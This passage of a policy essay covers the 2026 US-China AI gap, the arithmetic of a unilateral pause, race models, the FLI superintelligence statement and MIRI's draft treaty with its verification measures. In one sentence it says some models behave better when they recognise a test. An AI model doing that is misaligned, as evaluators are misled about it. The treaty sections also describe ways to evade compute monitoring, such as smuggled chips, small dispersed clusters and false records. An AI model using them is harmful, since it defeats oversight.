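It then finds the values that best fit the results. This allows a comparison across many tests, but somebody still has to choose the tests. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, which makes its estimate more credible than one based on a developer's choice of tests. On a public set of programming problems, V4 solved 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a private programming test, which developers could not have practised on, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

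The estimates fell somewhat that summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the Chinese model, released in June, matched the overall performance of an American model from six months earlier and the cyberattack skills of one from four months earlier. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which voters on a public comparison site preferred to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had reset the race overnight. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

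British and American government testers, however, found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's software, K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so in about 20. The evaluation covered only cyber capabilities, so it can't show that K3 was far behind in everything, but officials who worry about military uses care particularly about these capabilities.

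Percentages are the least informative measure. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a 6% gap in June 2026. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in a state-owned newspaper, put it at about 3%. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports Stanford's figure of 2.7%, from a ranking in which the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. Only the difference has a meaning on a scale like this. On the standard formula, a 39-point lead means that people choose the American model about 56% of the time:

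1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Nobody can subtract the length of a pause from that.

The gap between open and closed models shows how soon capabilities spread to everyone, not only to China. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and May 2026, or six months if catching up meant scoring strictly higher than the closed model. The average difference in scores was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this gap is similar to China's lag. Epoch AI warns that the gap between open and closed models may be larger than it estimates, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models.

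None of these figures measures how well a country uses AI in its army or factories, or how much a month's lead is worth. They also change over time. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

### What a pause would do to the lead

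The sum applied to the claims of 2023 works for a pause of any length. For a lead of *L* months, a unilateral pause of *P* months and a follower that keeps a share *r* of its normal pace,

lead after the pause = *L* − *rP*

A six-month pause would cut a seven-month lead to one month if the follower kept its full pace, and to four months if it slowed to half that pace. The table shows the effect of a six-month pause on several of the measured leads.

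| Lead before the pause | Left if *r* = 1 | Left if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's minimum) | follower 2 months ahead | 1 month |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 1 month | 4 months |
| 8 months (CAISI, spring 2026) | 2 months | 5 months |
| 14 months (Epoch AI's maximum) | 8 months | 11 months |

During a unilateral pause, a lead of *L* months disappears after *L*/*r* months, where *r* is China's pace as a fraction of full pace. A seven-month lead would last seven months if China worked at full pace and 14 months at half pace. The objection that a pause would give China the lead is therefore weak against a short unilateral pause when the gap is wide, but strong against a long one at almost any measured gap.

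A follower may slow down when the leader stops because it has been learning from the leader. It can train its models on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation), but they eventually run out of things to learn if the leader's models don't improve. It can copy methods that the leader publishes. It also saves money by knowing which ideas have already worked, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1.

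Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that distillation helped Chinese laboratories stay "right on our heels". In his written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he nevertheless named access to advanced chips as the most important factor America could control. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would benefit from restrictions on them. China's embassy said the accusation that Moonshot had copied American models was entirely unfounded. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so weak at cyberattacks but so strong elsewhere.

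One estimate allows a rough guess at *r*. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give it a 13-month lead if nobody copied, and that distillation removed about half of that. If copying always removes half of whatever gap Chinese companies' own work leaves, and that work continues at full speed, then after a pause of *P* months

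lead = (13 − *P*) ÷ 2 = 6.5 − 0.5*P*

That is the formula above with *r* = 0.5, and a six-month pause would leave a lead of three and a half months. The true value of *r* could well be higher, because American models would stay in use during a pause on training and Chinese companies could use the time to learn from them. The United States could lower *r* by restricting chips and distillation while it paused.

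If copying matters this much, racing has less to recommend it too, because part of any extra American progress soon reaches China.

### Racing to the precipice

A lead could also affect how careful the leader is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

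A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. It holds back as long as

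*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader chooses full safety.

In the model, a larger lead (Δ) makes the winner safer, which supports the case officials make for preserving the American lead. A unilateral pause that used up the lead without making anything safer would increase the danger. But the model doesn't support using a lead to go faster, because its leader uses the whole lead for caution, as FLI and other pause advocates wanted. Rubio's "non-negotiable" and Vance's "enslaved" suggest high enmity (*e*), and the leader cuts the most safety when enmity is high.

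Armstrong and his colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that China has a changing group of dozens of strong AI companies, which is a concern if true. Knowing more about rivals' capabilities also increased the danger in the model, because a team that knows its rival is close has a reason to take less care over safety. If so, publishing the size of the lead every few months could do some harm. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and real governments would need information about each other to make one.

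The model also assumes that there is one winner, that followers don't copy the leader, and that every team understands the risk. A developer who doubts the danger, as LeCun does, might cut safety measures even without a rival.

### Does China think it is in this race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in a 2018 paper that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to neglect safety and governments to distrust each other, even if the race was imaginary. American politicians misjudged an earlier rivalry after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. They warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

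Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, makes a similar argument about the present. In Washington, she asked people who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how big it had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the problem is more psychological than technical. Evaluations keep showing China behind, but people point to its other strengths, many of which she thinks matter little for frontier models. Her question is a good test of the lead objection, because someone who can't name a lead large enough to permit a pause is objecting to every unilateral pause, whatever the evaluations show.

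Chinese policy gives some support to the view that the race is misdescribed. In August 2025, the State Council set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including having most of the country use AI agents and devices by 2027, but it set no target date for AGI. Brookings reports that when America offered to sell better chips, China approved only some imports and attached conditions meant to keep its own industry growing. If the Chinese government believed a few months would decide the world's future, it would probably have taken every chip it could get.

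China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies have had to undergo a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public, though it deals mostly with political content. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies. Three days after the Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. A government-backed safety framework published that September lists loss of human control among the risks.

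This is evidence that Chinese officials take some of the dangers seriously, but it doesn't show that they would agree to stop. None of these measures limits the size of a training run. At the same Politburo meeting, Xi told officials to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI", which Chhabra cites as proof that the Communist Party means to overtake America. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, October 2026) reported that neither government seemed willing to slow down.

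Some evidence also suggests that Chinese developers are less careful about misuse. In tests by CAISI, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but none of ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit a software flaw. Its weights are public, so users can remove its safeguards. The claim that rivals would be less careful therefore has more support than it had in 2023. But this evidence concerns what users can do with a model, and doesn't show that Chinese companies are more likely to lose control of one during training.

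In 2025, neither the United States nor China raised with the other whether China would pause if the United States did. The talks that began in 2026 had more modest aims.

### Schmidt's second answer

In March 2025, Eric Schmidt, who had said in 2023 that a pause would "simply benefit China", proposed a different way to restrain the United States and China. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no country could safely race for a monopoly on superintelligence. Its rivals would have reason to stop the project before it either put them at that country's mercy or endangered everyone by escaping control.

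"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, described a standoff it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate through AI could spy on the project, then sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. The paper argued that this threat would deter both sides from making the attempt. It recommended that governments make their intentions clear and build data centres away from cities, so that sabotage would be less likely to start a war. It also recommended keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and making more chips and drones in America.

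The possibility of sabotage challenges the lead objection in a way that measurements of the lead can't. If a country that is behind can wreck the leader's work, it doesn't need to catch up. A seven-month lead may then be impossible to turn into lasting dominance, and racing to win would be dangerous for the winner too.

Schmidt still opposed a pause. He and his co-authors rejected a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger one, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped. This was close to his position in 2023, but his remedy had changed. In 2023 he trusted companies to agree on guardrails while America kept developing AI. He now accepted that America should hold back from one kind of project because China could punish it for going ahead.

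The threat works only if each side can tell when the other has gone too far. A missile launch is obvious, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like the one before it. If a government waits for certainty, it may act too late, but if it acts early, it may attack an ordinary commercial data centre. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal also involved destroying data centres, but he wanted a treaty to set a known limit first. Without an agreed limit, each government has to guess what its rival will tolerate.

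## October 2025: the call to prohibit superintelligence and its critics

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought rival states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence, whereas the Future of Life Institute wanted to ban it. On 22 October 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories call for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be done safely and under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

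The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The new statement sets no end date and no limit on compute. It covers a kind of system that nobody had built, so companies could go on training ordinary models. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, who signed both, as saying that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition" in the text he signed.

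Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign the 2023 letter but signed the October 2025 statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he pointed out that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, and that if they were right, any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that time. He also regretted having welcomed the 2023 letter, because opponents had since used it to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if everyone with such worries wanted an immediate pause.

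O'Brien (2025) reported that the signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, evangelical leaders and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By July 2026, 71,390 people had signed, but about nine in ten of them had done so within the first ten days.

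Geoffrey Hinton also signed the October 2025 statement. He had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because China wouldn't stop and nobody could check compliance. The new statement doesn't solve either problem, since it includes no means of enforcement.

### The objections of Ball and Krishnan

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, had helped write America's AI Action Plan while working at the White House. Mowshowitz reports that Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that unless countries coordinated, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. Coordination would require a global body with almost unlimited power, which he thought would be worse.

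Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. But Mowshowitz noted that Krishnan had also said he didn't expect even AGI any time soon. If so, a ban on superintelligence would not affect any of the AI that Krishnan expected to see for years. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) objected more broadly that the statement was a futile attempt to halt technological progress.

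Ball set out his case at length that November in a podcast debate with Max Tegmark, which appears in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He argued that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that the definition would probably cover things people want. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, was better than anyone at programming and legal reasoning, and sped up AI research. He expected something like it by about 2030 and didn't think it would be inherently dangerous.

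FLI's own texts define superintelligence differently. In the statement, it significantly outperforms everyone on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while in Hardin's press release it outperforms everyone at "most" of them. Ball's imagined system might be legal under one definition and illegal under the other.

Ball also worried that a ban would give an approved group a monopoly on superintelligence research. He said somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence and test them in a controlled setting to find out whether it is safe, and under a ban only that group could do so. Matthew Barnett had feared that enforcing a pause would eventually require a police state, but Ball thought tyranny could begin as soon as the group was licensed.

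This danger is real, but it doesn't come only from a ban. A few companies already build all the most advanced models. Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Ball also worries about the power AI companies would have if they were worth $50 trillion. To make his case, Ball would need to show that a licensed group would be harder to control than a company that won the race.

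Ball also feared that a regulator set up to prevent a catastrophe would end up protecting jobs. If the nine Supreme Court justices voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he wouldn't worry much about the results. But a panel of unions and other interested groups might block a useful model because it threatened people's work. Tegmark's account of the signatories gives this fear some support, because a regulator that had to satisfy them all would have a very wide remit. He said Mullen was concerned about losing control of AI, Bannon about workers coming to depend on handouts, and religious leaders about human dignity.

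Ball preferred to let people gain experience with AI, deal with harms through the courts and write standards gradually. He also favoured controls at physical choke points, such as requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. When Tegmark asked who would get compensation if everyone were dead, Ball conceded that lawsuits don't help with extinction, or with damage far beyond what a company can pay. Those were the harms the signatories most wanted to prevent.

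### Stating a goal before the means

Scott Alexander replied to Ball that a vague statement of values can be useful because it shows people that many others share their concern, and they can then work out a plan. He also asked why the plan Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark made a similar point, arguing that people were right to want to ban child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". In the debate he said the statement's vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature", because it would create the political will for experts to work out a law.

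Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz doubted that this was relevant, but it matters more than he allowed. People could support a ban on child labour without knowing the details because no plausible way of enforcing it would have been worse than child labour itself. With superintelligence, much of the disagreement is about how much harm enforcement would do. It's reasonable to state the goal first, but signing the statement is weak evidence that someone would support inspections of data centres or the treaties that others drafted soon afterwards.

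Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to waiting for proof of safety because he didn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, because he assumed FLI had added the conditions to make it more acceptable to people like Ball.

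In the debate, Tegmark described a licensing law modelled on drug regulation, the kind he had wanted in 2023. He said it could list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, without defining superintelligence. Ball said he was open to requiring some guarantees based on tests, depending on the details. He also remarked, correctly, that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. The lightest rule Tegmark said he would accept applied before a company launched a system, while the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

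Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. In fact, it harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, and very few of them were American, because the US Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug. The true history supports his argument better than his version does, since a regulator that demanded evidence in advance prevented most of the harm in its own country.

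Shapira, the host, thought the two men's policies followed entirely from how likely they considered a catastrophe. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at 0.01% "or something like that", although Shapira's recap gives 0.1%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI stayed unregulated. He cited a calculation he did with MIT students, in which a popular method of supervising superintelligence failed 92% of the time under their most optimistic assumptions, though that is not the chance that every method fails.

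This large difference only partly explains the disagreement. Even Ball's 0.01% implies 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion, which would justify a good deal of regulation if regulation removed the risk. Ball's position also depends on his belief that a licensing system would work badly and might make AI less safe.

### Who would declare a consensus?

FLI's statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how many must agree. Even Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagreed in 2023 about whether advanced AI was dangerous. Tegmark wanted the judges to have no financial interest in the outcome. That is sensible, but it would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best.

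Governments could ask a group like the panel that wrote the *International AI Safety Report* to report on whether the condition had been met. They would still have to make the political decision about how much risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thought developers should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things.

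The wording also requires agreement that development "will be done" safely, so the condition depends partly on how developers behave. Scientists might agree that a safe design exists and still doubt that a company hurrying to beat its rivals would follow it.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos parodied the statement by calling for a ban on supercolliders until scientists agreed that they wouldn't create a black hole and swallow the universe. In *AI 140 Trying to Hold the Line*, Mowshowitz replied that physicists had reached exactly that consensus before anyone built the machines. It was a good answer, but physicists had evidence from nature of a kind that AI researchers lack for superintelligence. Cosmic rays with more energy than any collider produces had been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it.

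### Can anyone show that an unbuilt system is safe?

Tegmark pointed out that the builders of a nuclear reactor have to calculate the risk of a meltdown before they get permission to start. He said the risk must be less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. Engineers can make this calculation because they know how often pumps and valves fail and what happens when they do. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a neural network might fail.

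Testing alone would be a poor substitute. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that the chance of losing control was below one in 10,000 each time a system ran. It would need about 30,000 runs without a failure:

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The runs would also have to resemble real use, and a single failure might be irreversible.

Ball noted that aviation regulators set standards for a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, rather than asking for proof that the plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write similar standards for a system as general as advanced AI.

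Researchers could still learn a lot without building superintelligence, because the statement allows weaker systems. They could test control methods on each new generation of these. So Ball was wrong if he meant that a ban would stop safety research altogether. But the more a superintelligence differed from the tested systems, the less reliable the evidence from them would be. Some models also already behave better when they recognise a test.

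If the ban allowed an approved team to build a superintelligent system in order to test it, Ball's worry about a monopoly would apply. Without that exception, scientists would have to reach their consensus from theory and weaker models, and the ban could last indefinitely.

### What the polls asked

Alongside the statement, FLI published a poll by the firm Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or only once people had confirmed that it could be made safe and controllable, including 30% who said never. Another 16% were content with development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the firm classed 16% as ambiguous.

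Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported that 64% also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Such a pause goes further than the statement, which doesn't ask anyone to stop training current models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development.

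Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" is much weaker. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, and he counted everyone else as opposed to a race. His 95% therefore includes about 11% who wanted normal commercial development, and people who were unsure or whose views were ambiguous.

Support for a pause also overlapped with support for very different policies. Regulating AI "like software" was among the three most popular approaches overall, although governments regulate most software lightly. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was their most popular option, so some must have supported both. Respondents apparently judged each proposal separately rather than choosing between them.

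PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes an earlier YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In September 2023, 63% of 1,118 voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The similar result suggests FLI's figure was not due to chance, but the two polls' questions were too different to show a trend.

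Independent surveys found a more divided public. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found "mixed views" on AI, with people seeing both risks and benefits. In a Quinnipiac poll that FLI cites, 44% expected AI to do more harm than good and 38% expected the opposite. Neither result contradicts FLI's, since someone can like today's AI and still oppose superintelligence.

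Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, at the White House, blamed public hostility on a well-funded campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Quinnipiac result shows that the unease wasn't confined to FLI's own poll, but polls of this kind can't show where people got their opinions.

The headline results also don't show how many people would still want a pause if China didn't pause, if a pause delayed new medicines, or if enforcing it required inspections abroad. In FLI's poll, 59% thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 67% said the same of solving major scientific problems.

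Public opinion matters for lifting the ban as well as for imposing it. If the 30% who said "never" didn't change their minds, support for superintelligence could not exceed 70%, even if every scientist thought it was safe. FLI hasn't said whether 70% support would count as strong public buy-in, or whether a poll would be enough to establish it.

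## Late 2025 and 2026: treaty drafts and whether a halt could be verified

In 2023, Jason Matheny told the Senate that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to broker. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put a moratorium into treaty form. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence but did not explain how anyone would enforce it. The following month, MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a complete treaty text with fifteen articles and a long commentary. It is the fullest answer pause advocates have given to the enforceability objection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented the case for it under the same title at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe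 and Ethical AI, describing it as what the ban in the October statement could look like in practice.

### What the draft forbids

Under the draft, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would examine the code and the training data. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could use up to 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. A new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor the approved runs, pause any that showed worrying abilities, and grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. It would answer to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

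This ceiling is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and a thousandth of the cap Aguirre proposed in 2025. DeepSeek used three times the ceiling to train V3, the model underlying R1. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using them, so the best models in use would be ones that nobody could legally train again. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the low figure on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, that existing models are already strong, and that algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't support any particular number. In 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz thought a ceiling ten times higher was unrealistic.

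The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would make the ceiling less effective. Members would have to stop work on much better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to train a model across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or industrial robots, could continue. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no way to halt progress without it.

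Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain facts about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered them, even someone outside government. American courts have never settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech. The rule would be harder to apply to AI, because researchers have already published many of the methods and tens of thousands of people understand them.

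### Finding the chips

Inspectors can't see an algorithm from outside a building, so the draft relies on controlling hardware. Some of the tools already exist, including satellites, sales records and ordinary inspections. Others, such as chips that reliably report what they are doing, are still in early research. The Coalition Technical Body, its register of chips and its network of inspectors are only proposals.

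Monitoring would start at the chip factories, above all TSMC's in Taiwan. The draft's commentary suggests also monitoring the two or three companies that dominate production of the fast memory AI chips need. Inspectors would record each new chip when it was made and track it until it was installed in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Monitoring chip production is probably the easiest part of the plan, since governments know where the factories are and nobody could build a rival one unnoticed. China has a growing chip industry, so the plan needs inspectors there too. Taiwan's legal status complicates inspections there, but Taiwan already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

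Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member government would have to locate every existing cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Members would submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction, because someone might repair them.

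MIRI chose the limit of 16 chips so that anyone training in secret on a smaller cluster would make very slow progress. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when it uses 8-bit numbers, a low precision that developers now use for some training. If 16 of them run at half that speed, together they perform

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

and to reach the prohibited amount of training they need

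10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

The same cluster would pass 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in just over a week. It would take about 42 years to match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.

Larger clusters train faster but are easier to find. The table gives the draft's figures for how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, when MIRI expects governments to have registered them, and how useful satellite and aerial images would be.

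| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Satellite and aerial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful |

On this schedule, governments would register each size of cluster at about the time it could finish a prohibited run, which leaves almost no margin for delay. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives members 120 days to register everything above 16 chips, while the table allows until the second year for the smallest clusters. If MIRI's own estimate is right, many members would miss the 120-day deadline without trying to cheat and would be hard to distinguish from members that were hiding something.

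The largest sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat. A government might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, but inspectors could visit the smelters. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, MIRI thinks governments could probably find sites of around 10,000 chips, and it expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

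To find small clusters, governments would have to use sales records, compulsory reporting, rewards for handing chips over, and officers posing as buyers. These methods could work well against a company or a private group, but they are much weaker if the government running the search is the one hiding the chips.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to make sure nobody is training a forbidden model on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments could begin physical inspections immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres.

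With the methods of 2025, chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only answer users' questions. Inspectors could use this difference, because chips connected by slow cables can still run existing models but can't easily train new ones. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, and install cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them.

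Operators would also have to declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared work to see whether they got the same results. They wouldn't need to rerun much of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator of a 10,000-chip site keeps a record for each hour and uses false records to hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes about 28 hours. If inspectors rerun a random tenth of the records, the chance that they check at least one false record is

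1 − 0.9²⁸ ≈ 95%

This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record, which isn't yet certain. AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, depending on the order in which they round the numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers methods including partial reruns, exact replication, network taps, and sensors that estimate how much computing a site has done. It arranges them in six layers, some on the chips, some beside them and some that depend on people, so a cheat would have to get past several different checks.

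The most convenient method would be to build monitoring into the chips, which could report their location and work to a remote inspector, or need regular permission to keep computing, as Aguirre had proposed. Current AI chips have some of the necessary security features, but no tracking software that an inspector could trust, and an owner could refuse to install an update. The draft cites a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop a system secure enough to withstand secret cheating by governments, though less secure versions might be ready within months. In late 2025, MIRI knew of no significant progress since that estimate. It thought that once the system was developed, governments could fit it to existing chips in another one or two years if they were already tracking them. On these figures, reliable remote monitoring would be ready three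 to seven years after serious work begins.

Until then, inspectors would have to work on site. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This check would be reliable but very disruptive, because it would also stop people from using existing AI.

People are the other main source of evidence, because a secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. The draft would void confidentiality agreements that stop them, forbid retaliation against them or their families, and offer them asylum abroad. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and engineers, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them and notice if many left their jobs at once. MIRI acknowledges that this would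 be much less useful against a handful of people trying out a new kind of AI on ordinary computers. Governments would also have to keep track of scientists who had done nothing wrong.

### Chips that inspectors never find

Smuggling is the most immediate difficulty. The draft's appendix estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China despite American export controls. The estimate is very rough, and with so much uncertainty about how many chips are missing, nobody could confidently declare China's register complete. Gathered in one place, 100,000 of these chips could reach the treaty's ceiling in three hours and GPT-4's training compute in about two and a half days.

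A site that large would be easy to see from space. Dividing the chips among many small sites would make them harder to spot by satellite, but the owner could not then train with all of them at once using normal methods. Smuggled chips are therefore most dangerous when combined with distributed training, in which computers in different places train one model.

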